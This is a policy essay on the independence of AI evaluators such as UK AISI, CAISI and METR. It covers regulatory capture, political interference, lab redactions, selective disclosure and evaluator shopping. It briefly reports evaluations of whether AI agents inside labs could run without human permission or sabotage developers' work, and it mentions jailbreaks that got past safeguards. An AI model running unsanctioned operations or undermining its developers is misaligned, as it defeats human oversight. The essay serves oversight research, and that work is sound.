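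UK AISI lost early access to an Anthropic model in September 2026, two months after publishing its results on cheating. The White House reportedly asked for new models to be held back from Britain, and that explains the loss better than retaliation does, though the timing looks suspicious.

Evaluators also depend on labs for practical help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. OpenAI kept engineers in Washington during CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power. An agency with $10 million a year can hardly refuse this help, but its ability to test Anthropic's models could then depend partly on computers that Anthropic supplies.

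So far this arrangement is much milder than the one at Boeing. The labs' engineers help the tests run, and there is no sign that they decide the results. The distinction between helping and deciding could become unclear if a lab's engineer were the only one who could tell whether a strange score was a bug or a real danger.

### People who cross between labs and evaluators

People began moving between AI labs and government testing institutes almost as soon as the institutes were founded. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who had founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. There is no public evidence that any of them favoured a lab while in government.

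Excluding people with this background would leave few qualified candidates. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, said on *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that labs hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible outside ones. Borrowing staff from a lab for a fixed period would fill some gaps, but von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila that such secondments raise the same revolving-door concerns.

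The research on bank regulators suggests that testers may have career reasons to be tough. A lab wants to hire people who can break safeguards, and a tester proves that skill by finding serious flaws. But the tester can prove it just as well in a private report as in a public one. A tester who hopes to work for a lab could therefore search hard for flaws and still prefer not to embarrass the lab.

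### Testing an industry while promoting it

Some agencies have had to both promote and regulate an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split the commission up in 1974, and the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. Wei and colleagues say that a captured agency may fulfil only one of its two missions.

CAISI similarly both tests models and serves as what NIST calls "industry's primary point of contact" in government. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes business. UK AISI is part of DSIT, whose memoranda with labs also cover public services and investment. Officials who want a company to build a data centre may not welcome a harsh report on its latest model.

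CAISI's published work shows how hard it is to tell whether the exchange makes evaluators serve the labs. In September 2025 it reported that, with a common jailbreak, the safest model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof of American superiority. Earlier that month, American labs had announced flaws in their own systems that CAISI had reported to them privately, after fixing most of them.

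An evaluator that favoured its own country's industry would behave this way, but so would a neutral one, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and CAISI could test them without permission or a confidentiality agreement. The difference between 94% and 8% may also be real.

### Has anyone softened a finding?

Evaluators have published several findings that a lab would rather have avoided. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. American testers had got past its safeguards in most cases by using publicly known jailbreaks. In 2026 UK AISI published its results on cheating, and its tests of GPT-5.5 weakened the case that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unique.

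These reports make strong capture unlikely, at least in Britain. They are weaker evidence against occasional softening of findings, because outsiders can't compare the published reports with earlier drafts. Moreover, in Laffont and Tirole's model, a captured agency appears to find less but publishes nothing false.

The table applies the standard of proof to four decisions that might look like capture.

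| Decision | Did the public lose? | Did labs cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum review under the executive order cut from 90 days to 30, 2026 | Disputed: testers get less time, but 30 days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU's benchmark | Probably in part: some in the industry had wanted 14 days |
| CAISI told to pause its public reports, June 2026 | Yes: the public lost access to its findings | No evidence; OpenAI had just called for a stronger CAISI |
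| UK AISI stopped covering bias and free speech, February 2025 | Disputed: it looks at fewer harms but can study severe ones more closely | No evidence, although the government announced its Anthropic partnership the same day |
| Anthropic offered CAISI staff and computing power, June 2026 | Not so far: the help may improve tests | Yes, though under government pressure |

The shorter review comes closest to meeting the standard, but it shows industry influence over a president's order, not over an evaluator's judgement.

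### The case for staying close to the labs

Keeping evaluators at a distance from labs would make repairs like those of 2025 much harder. Those repairs came from weekly meetings, shared designs and specially prepared models, which a lab would not have offered to evaluators it distrusted.

*Tripartism* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1991) treats regulation as a repeated game. In each round a firm can comply or cheat, and the agency can be flexible or punish. Over many rounds both do better by cooperating, since the agency gets honest information and the firm avoids pointless penalties. But the long acquaintance, trust and official discretion that make cooperation possible also make it easier for the firm to capture the agency.

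They proposed adding a third player, a public-interest group that would see everything the agency sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm and have the same power to prosecute. An official could still forgive a small lapse, but only in view of a group with no reason to protect the firm. Because the firm might try to win over the group as well, rival groups could compete to take the group's place.

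Ayres and Braithwaite also accepted that some leniency benefits the public. An evaluator that waits to announce a flaw until the lab has fixed it helps the lab, but also avoids telling criminals how to exploit the flaw. An observer could check whether the delay lasted only as long as the repair.

Publishing a report in full would be dangerous when it explains how to defeat a safeguard, but a few outsiders with security clearances could compare drafts with final versions. This would provide the missing evidence on whether findings are softened. None of the published agreements gives an outside group this role, and the American government has fought to keep even the framework's text from Protect Democracy.

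### When politicians control the tester

An evaluator can also end up serving the government of the day. Wei and colleagues don't count this as regulatory capture unless industry influence caused it, even if companies benefit. Other groups may also try to sway an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions lawyers, media companies, universities and others whose economic interests AI could threaten.

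Early in 2025, the Trump administration targeted the American institute in mass firings of recently hired federal employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Most of the institute's staff were new enough to be at risk. While Elon Musk was leading DOGE, the government's cost-cutting effort, his company xAI signed an agreement to work with the institute. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported concerns about conflicts of interest. Musk had influence over the jobs of the people who would test his company's models, although no published evidence shows that he used it to affect a test. The institute survived the initial cuts partly because members of Congress and much of the tech industry supported it.

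Politics also seems to have decided who ran CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

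Burns, a former Anthropic employee, shouldn't judge the company's models, but CAISI could have handled that by keeping him out of those tests. Removing him altogether looks more political, because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Fall, the head of CAISI, left after three months. An official told The Next Web that his appointment had always been temporary (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

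The order to stop publishing is the clearest example of interference. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave it, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. CAISI could continue testing, so labs and agencies could still learn the results while the public could not. More recently, officials asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

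Well-connected companies may also bypass the evaluator. When Amazon found the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, its government contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) objects that the officials alerted had not been involved in the earlier evaluations, and asks whether a similar call about an OpenAI model would have led to a similar order. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it both invests in Anthropic and sells its own models. But it had found a real gap in the safeguards, which a company ought to report.

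A month before the export controls, Loesel (2026) warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government able to block releases could extract concessions from labs. It might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask a lab to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel wanted to keep CAISI's tests voluntary. Anthropic had volunteered for testing, but that did not protect it from the export controls in June.

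### Would a FINRA for AI be more independent?

One proposal would move much of the testing out of government. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis hoped to have the AI body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

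Kahn (2026) describes the plan in *A FINRA for AI?* The leading labs would pay for the body, and its board would include independent experts and open-source community members. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits of whether labs met the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory.

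Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what the tests would cover, who would pay and what the SEC would do (Claims Journal, 2026). Officials circulated a draft order to create the body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

FINRA's record is mixed. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. Kahn reports that a consultancy that advises securities lawyers counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. This evidence suggests leniency, but it doesn't prove that the brokerages caused it.

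An AI version of FINRA would depend more on each of its members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand a dispute with almost any one of them. If five labs shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide 20% of its budget. A lab that was free to withdraw its funding could retaliate for a harsh report by doing so, as well as by withholding its models.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that labs use only internally, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or access. It also proposes keeping industry money out of decisions about what counts as safe. Labs could pay for shared testing tools, but institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations.

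Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, to reduce any one lab's influence over the budget. The levy would only partly achieve this, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, similar to FINRA's 12 to 10. Kat Duffy argued in the discussion with Klonick and colleagues that an independent majority may not be enough, because public members can have the same incentives as the industry.

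Thomas's rules for choosing the board have a bigger weakness. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the current independent members. This would keep out people whom the industry doesn't respect, but it would also let labs block anyone they expected to be too strict. Lab employees would also serve on the committees that draft the rules.

The plan has advantages over CAISI. The body could pay AI engineers around $1 million a year, which Thomas considers the going rate and Congress would never allow for civil servants. Labs might also support enforcement against their rivals, but a small group of companies that expect to face the same examiner could just as easily be lenient with one another. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, argues that such bodies should help regulate AI but never do so alone. Some conservatives oppose them altogether.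 The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that an earlier Examiner article attacked them as opaque and unaccountable, but suggests that one may suit AI.

Thomas argues for the private board mainly because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any government supervisor will follow the party in power. Only the board could remove its own members, but the supervisor would still approve the budget, could veto new board members, and could write its own rules if the body failed to act. The White House would therefore still have some direct ways to protect or punish a particular lab, though fewer than it has with CAISI.

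## Can labs choose what testers see and what the public learns?

Labs can largely choose both. A lab decides which version of a model testers receive, how long before release they receive it, which safeguards it has, and how much internal information they get. Even an evaluator with no wish to please the lab can report only on the model it received, and can publish only what the lab or the evaluator's own government allows. Rights to review reports, redactions, official secrecy, and summaries written by the lab all affect what the public learns.

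### What labs can keep from testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with months for earlier models. Testers also often examined an earlier version of a model than the one released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the versions were basically identical. That may be true, but only OpenAI could compare the versions. The same month METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might have improved the model's results.

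Short windows are not inevitable, since UK AISI had months for its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which was not tied to one launch.

Labs also decide how much of their own evidence to share. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, it received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In 2025 METR had received both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By comparing the two versions, a reviewer can tell whether the cuts change the argument.

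Models that a lab uses only internally are the easiest to keep from government testers. The published agreements and announcements mostly concern models that labs plan to release, so governments may never test a model that isn't released. Staff may still use that model to write code or run experiments, and give it access to the lab's own systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons lists weak controls on internal use among the gaps in British policy.

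A private project has shown that outsiders can examine such models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. METR examined each company at a set time instead of waiting for a launch, so no company could avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model unreleased.

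But any of the four companies could have left the project without the public finding out. METR offered this option to get them to join. As a result, readers know which companies finished, but not whether another one started and withdrew when the findings looked bad.

A lab's own government can also restrict what foreign testers see. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, making it the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release. The White House had asked for new models to be withheld, and Politico later traced that request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, although the first reports made the decision look like Anthropic's. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes an official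 who called this US policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access after all. But he would not promise that the arrangement would last, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). On 3 December the Foreign Office told MPs, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute was still testing the most capable models before deployment. Neither statement specified how much time the testers would get or which versions they would see.

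### Why silence should count against a lab

If companies can prove the quality of their products, customers should assume that a silent company has something to hide, so a company with a good product should find it hard to stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained this in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

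Suppose labs' safeguards have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its score and can either prove it to customers or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every lab stayed silent, customers would assume the average score of 50, so any lab above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent labs all scored below 50 and averaged 25, which would give every lab above 25 a reason to publish. This continues until only a lab with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

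In practice many labs stay silent. Robert Verrecchia gave one reason in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), which is that publishing can be costly, for instance because it helps competitors. If publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 10 points, then a lab with score *t* is indifferent when its score minus the cost equals the average of the silent labs, which have scores from 0 to *t*:

> *t* − 10 = *t* ÷ 2

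This gives *t* = 20, so labs that score below 20 stay silent, and customers value them at 10. A lab that scores 15 could prove it, but would have only 5 left after the cost, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 10. The cutoff is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 no lab publishes.

Ronald Dye gave another reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Customers may not know whether a company has any information to disclose. If nobody has tested half of the labs, and customers can't tell which half, a lab with a bad result can stay silent and pass for untested. Customers can't assume that a silent lab had the worst result, because many silent labs are untested, and the average quality of untested labs is 50. The table shows the effect of each obstacle alone and of both together.

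| Cost of publishing | Share of labs with no test result | Tested labs that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None, except a lab with a score of zero |
| 10 | 0% | Those below 20 |
| 0 | 10% | Those below about 24 |
| 0 | 50% | Those below about 41 |
| 10 | 50% | Those below about 52 |

AI labs face both obstacles, since a detailed report on safeguards can help rivals and criminals, and the public often doesn't know whether a government has tested a particular model. Real audiences may also be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a disclosure game for money. Players with low numbers tended to withhold them, and the players who had to guess those numbers guessed too high.

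The example also makes the public's task easier than it is in practice, because each lab has a single score. A real model has hundreds of test results, and a lab can publish only the flattering ones without lying.

### What drug companies left out

Medicine is one of the few fields where selective disclosure can be measured, because a company seeking US approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its main clinical trials, whether or not it publishes them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in medical journals.

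The FDA had 74 trials on file. It considered 38 of them positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo, and 36 negative or questionable. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises what happened to them:

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

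Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) seemed positive, compared with 51% of all trials in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the full set.

The 11 relabelled trials show that forcing companies to publish does not ensure accurate reporting. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which added 31 trials of newer drugs, explains how a failed trial could be published as a success. Some articles left out unfavourable outcomes, and others replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. In five more cases, the article gave the disappointing result but the abstract concluded that the treatment worked. Readers could not have discovered the switched outcomes without the FDA's reviews.

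Reporting of antidepressant trials later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies had published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's verdict, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same method. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect roughly halved. But journals carried both positive trials of one drug, vilazodone, and none of its five negative ones.

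In between, medical journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had required them to report results. These rules probably helped, but the evidence is weak. The newer group has only four drugs, and its trials were about three times as large, which makes them harder to leave unpublished.

Drug companies ran these trials themselves, while a government evaluator's test of an AI model produces a result that someone outside the lab knows. But researchers could catch the drug companies only because the FDA's files also list the unpublished trials. AI tests have no equivalent list. The public knows roughly how many evaluations CAISI has completed, and UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But without a full list to compare with the handful of published reports, outsiders can't calculate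 what share of the bad results they have seen.

### What the labs published about their own models

Most of what the public learns about early tests comes from system cards, also called model cards, in which a lab describes a new model's abilities, safeguards and test results. In 2025, labs published some cards late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card only in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no card.

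Google said its release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither reason is absurd, since a lab can't write a long report on every minor version. But each lab alone decided what counted as experimental or minor, and people were already using the models.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

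A card can still reveal very little about what government testers found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, named the American and British institutes as pre-release testers and listed the dangers they had examined, but did not give their scores. Without the scores, a reader may assume that both governments were satisfied. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent that July was more useful because it disclosed that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks. In both cases, the lab chose how much to include.

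The evaluators can correct this impression by publishing their own results, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview. In the United States, CAISI can't do this for now because its public reports are paused. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO, Congress's auditor. A lab can therefore stay silent about its results, whether excellent or alarming, and blame the government's secrecy.

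### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The contracts between labs and governments are mostly unpublished, so the clearest view of how redaction works comes from a private evaluator, METR. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because an AI that improves its successors could leave regulators very little time to react. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

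METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers can't check much of the report's reasoning. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

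METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

METR has used that freedom to criticize Anthropic publicly. It published a critical review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In May, METR (2026) had written of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

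METR had also read a private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

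The public statement wasn't false, and a rounding dispute between 1.97 and 2 would normally be trivial. It mattered here because readers would compare the 2 with the company's threshold, and the public version left out the doubt. The omission was much like those in the antidepressant trials whose abstracts were rosier than their results, except that here an outsider had seen both versions and was free to point out the discrepancy.

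### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Security is the most convincing reason to withhold findings, since an attack on one model's filters may still work against other companies' models after the lab has fixed its own. The existence of a test can also be sensitive, because a leak could reveal a competitor's launch date or attract hackers to the tester. According to METR (2026), only its researchers directly involved in a test know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename.

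Redactions made for competitive reasons are harder to judge. Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down, so in its view a document that helped rivals move faster would be dangerous as well as commercially harmful. But a lab that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation and cut the same passages. Redactions can also hide embarrassing material that is next to real secrets. METR saw what Anthropic removed and did not accuse it of hiding such material, which is somewhat reassuring.

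The cuts still make a conclusion harder to assess when it depends on judgement. If UK AISI reports that a model finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a reader can understand the result without seeing the model's design. But METR's conclusion about Anthropic rested on evidence that METR said had "multiple plausible interpretations". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, and that the field can't develop standards while it relies on opaque judgement. On this view, it is too early to ask outsiders to certify that a lab is safe, and they should instead help make the evidence public so that other researchers can debate it.

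### Would a right to publish help?

A lab that disliked an evaluator's results could not suppress them if the evaluator had a guaranteed right to publish. METR's pilot with the four companies came close to giving METR this right. Earlier contracts had required METR to submit some reports for approval. In the pilot, the companies could remove their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report. As a courtesy, METR showed them a draft a week before publication, and it made small corrections and additions in response. The review period in NIST's consortium template is much longer, at 30 days.

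METR acknowledged that the new right did not end its dependence on the companies. Because it needs good relations with them, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful author would drop weak claims, but METR listed these decisions among the effects of its dependence, and readers can't tell how many borderline criticisms it would have kept if it hadn't needed to work with the companies again later in the year.

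A lab that knows a tester may publish everything has good reason to show the tester less. Anthropic is unlikely to have opened its internal data to METR for eleven weeks without the right to redact. A workable rule would therefore let the lab withhold details but guarantee publication of the tester's conclusions and of the fact that something is missing. The rule would need to bind governments too, since the White House stopped CAISI's reports.

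### What a public notice would add

A government could announce every test after the model's release, giving the dates, the version tested, the safeguards that were switched on and the general subject of anything withheld. The notice would reveal no findings, but a lab that withheld its result could no longer pass as untested, so its silence would look much more suspicious. In the worked example, suppose publishing a result hurts a lab as much as scoring 10 points lower. If half of the labs have no result and the public can't tell which, tested labs scoring below about 52 stay silent. Once everyone knows that a lab has a result, it stays silent only if it scored below 20.

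In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes something similar for the American framework, whose text remains secret. Officials would publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided, and would promptly announce any decision to restrict a model. She argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She also proposes a penalty for failing to report, such as a duty to alert Congress or an inspector general, because officials could otherwise treat the requirement as optional.

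Notices would have to come after a model's launch, or they would reveal the timing that labs and testers try to hide. But models that stay inside a company have no launch. Publishing a notice for each lab every six months, whether or not it had released anything, would solve this. If a lab dropped out halfway, the gap in its notices would be visible, whereas a lab could leave METR's pilot silently.

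Readers can't judge the quality of tests from a list of them. If a lab gave testers three days with a heavily filtered model, the notice would have to include those facts to be useful. "Details withheld for security reasons" could also become standard wording, and readers would soon stop drawing any conclusion from it.

### Would a minimum testing time be enough?

A fixed minimum testing period would deal with the most obvious abuse. Under the EU code's benchmark of 20 business days, UK AISI would have had about four weeks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of less than one. Anthropic would have had to provide the model at least three weeks earlier or delay the launch by as long. A shared minimum should also hurt careful labs less than a private promise, because their rivals would face the same wait.

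The rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on when the clock starts. If any version could start it, a lab could hand over a rough early one on the first day and the real one on the nineteenth. Restarting the clock after every change would be just as bad, because labs adjust their models until the last moment and might stop fixing flaws to keep a launch date. A sensible compromise is to start the clock when testers receive a working model close to the final one, along with the reduced-safeguard version they asked for, and to restart it only after a change large enough to alter the model's dangerous abilities. Someone other than the lab would have to decide which changes are large enough.

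De Mooy would also set a maximum time for testing, after which the lab could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This would protect labs from the open-ended wait that OpenAI faced with GPT-5.6. But if the maximum were close to the minimum, a lab could use up the testing time by answering questions slowly.

### Can elected overseers read what the public can't?

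Secret annexes, open only to certain lawmakers, could let someone outside the lab and the executive branch check the redactions. A dispute in Britain is now testing the idea. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

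Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting the case for not publishing such material but arguing that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a private copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason covers disclosure to competitors, not to a few MPs reading the document in confidence. If the company refuses again, it will need a different argument, most likely that Parliament might leak the document.

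That worry is reasonable. A business committee has far fewer vetted staff and secure rooms than an intelligence committee, and much less practice in keeping secrets. Its members would also need technical advisers to make sense of the evidence, and each adviser would add to the risk of a leak. If the members found something alarming, they could warn ministers, but could tell the public little more than that they were worried.

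A Commons committee can formally demand papers, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a foreign company that refuses. An access agreement could specify in advance who may read the full report and where. Without redoing METR's analysis, those readers could judge whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion, and whether any of the cuts protect the company's reputation more than its secrets.

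## Can labs shop for a friendlier evaluator?

Labs can shop for leniency whenever they choose who tests a model or which results to show, and companies in finance and pollution control have often obtained leniency this way. There is little evidence so far that labs do this with government testers. Only a few governments test frontier models, and UK AISI does not declare models safe, so labs cannot seek official approval from it. When UK AISI missed out on an important model in September 2026, the White House seems to have had more to do with it than the lab. Shopping for leniency would become much easier if lawmakers let labs hire private verifiers.

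### How shopping works

A lab can pick its evaluator. Suppose three evaluators wrongly pass 2%, 8% and 20% of the dangerous models they test. If models were assigned to evaluators at random, 10% of the dangerous ones would pass. A lab that knows the evaluators' reputations would choose the most lenient, and 20% of its dangerous models would pass, even though no evaluator had changed its standards.

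A lab can also *pick its result*, by getting several tests and showing only the best one. This works even if all the evaluators are honest and equally strict. If each wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three passes it is

> 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

If the model needed a pass from all three, the chance would be 0.1³, or 0.1%.

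Finally, a lab can *play evaluators against each other* by telling one that another asks for less, for example that it needs only a week or doesn't insist on a reduced-safeguard model. This is the most harmful practice in the long run because strict evaluators have to relax their demands or lose access, and then even a lab that never shops around gets a weaker test.

Requiring a pass from every evaluator makes it more likely that a safe model will be wrongly failed. The table also uses an assumed 10% chance that each evaluator wrongly fails a safe model.

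| Passes needed from three evaluators | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The figures also depend on the evaluators making different mistakes. If 5% of dangerous models have a flaw that all three evaluators would miss, perhaps because they use the same public tests, and each evaluator's total error rate is still 10%, a lab that needs only one pass would get a dangerous model approved 19% of the time. The lab would therefore gain less from shopping around. But a rule that all three must agree would let through 5% of dangerous models, about 50 times as many as before. A second evaluator therefore adds much less protection if it copies the first one's methods.

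### Credit ratings

A company that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how this can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. In their model, agencies make unbiased estimates, but the seller sees the estimates and publishes the most flattering one, so investors who don't allow for this pay too much.

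Ratings are inflated more for complex products, because agencies disagree more about them. If ratings typically miss the true value by 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest of three will be about 1.7 points too high on average, and if they typically miss by 10, about 8.5 points too high. Frontier models are among the more complex products, since testers have few settled methods and can get different scores by giving a model different tools or more time.

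More competition between credit rating agencies may make their ratings less reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which from the mid-1990s challenged the two long-dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). They compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where its share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about those industries might explain part of the pattern.

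*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang, 2013) examines complex bundles of debt sold before the 2008 financial crisis. Products with a top rating from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one. This helps to separate the kinds of shopping, because if sellers had only been picking results, the products with two top ratings should have been safer. The agencies had also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

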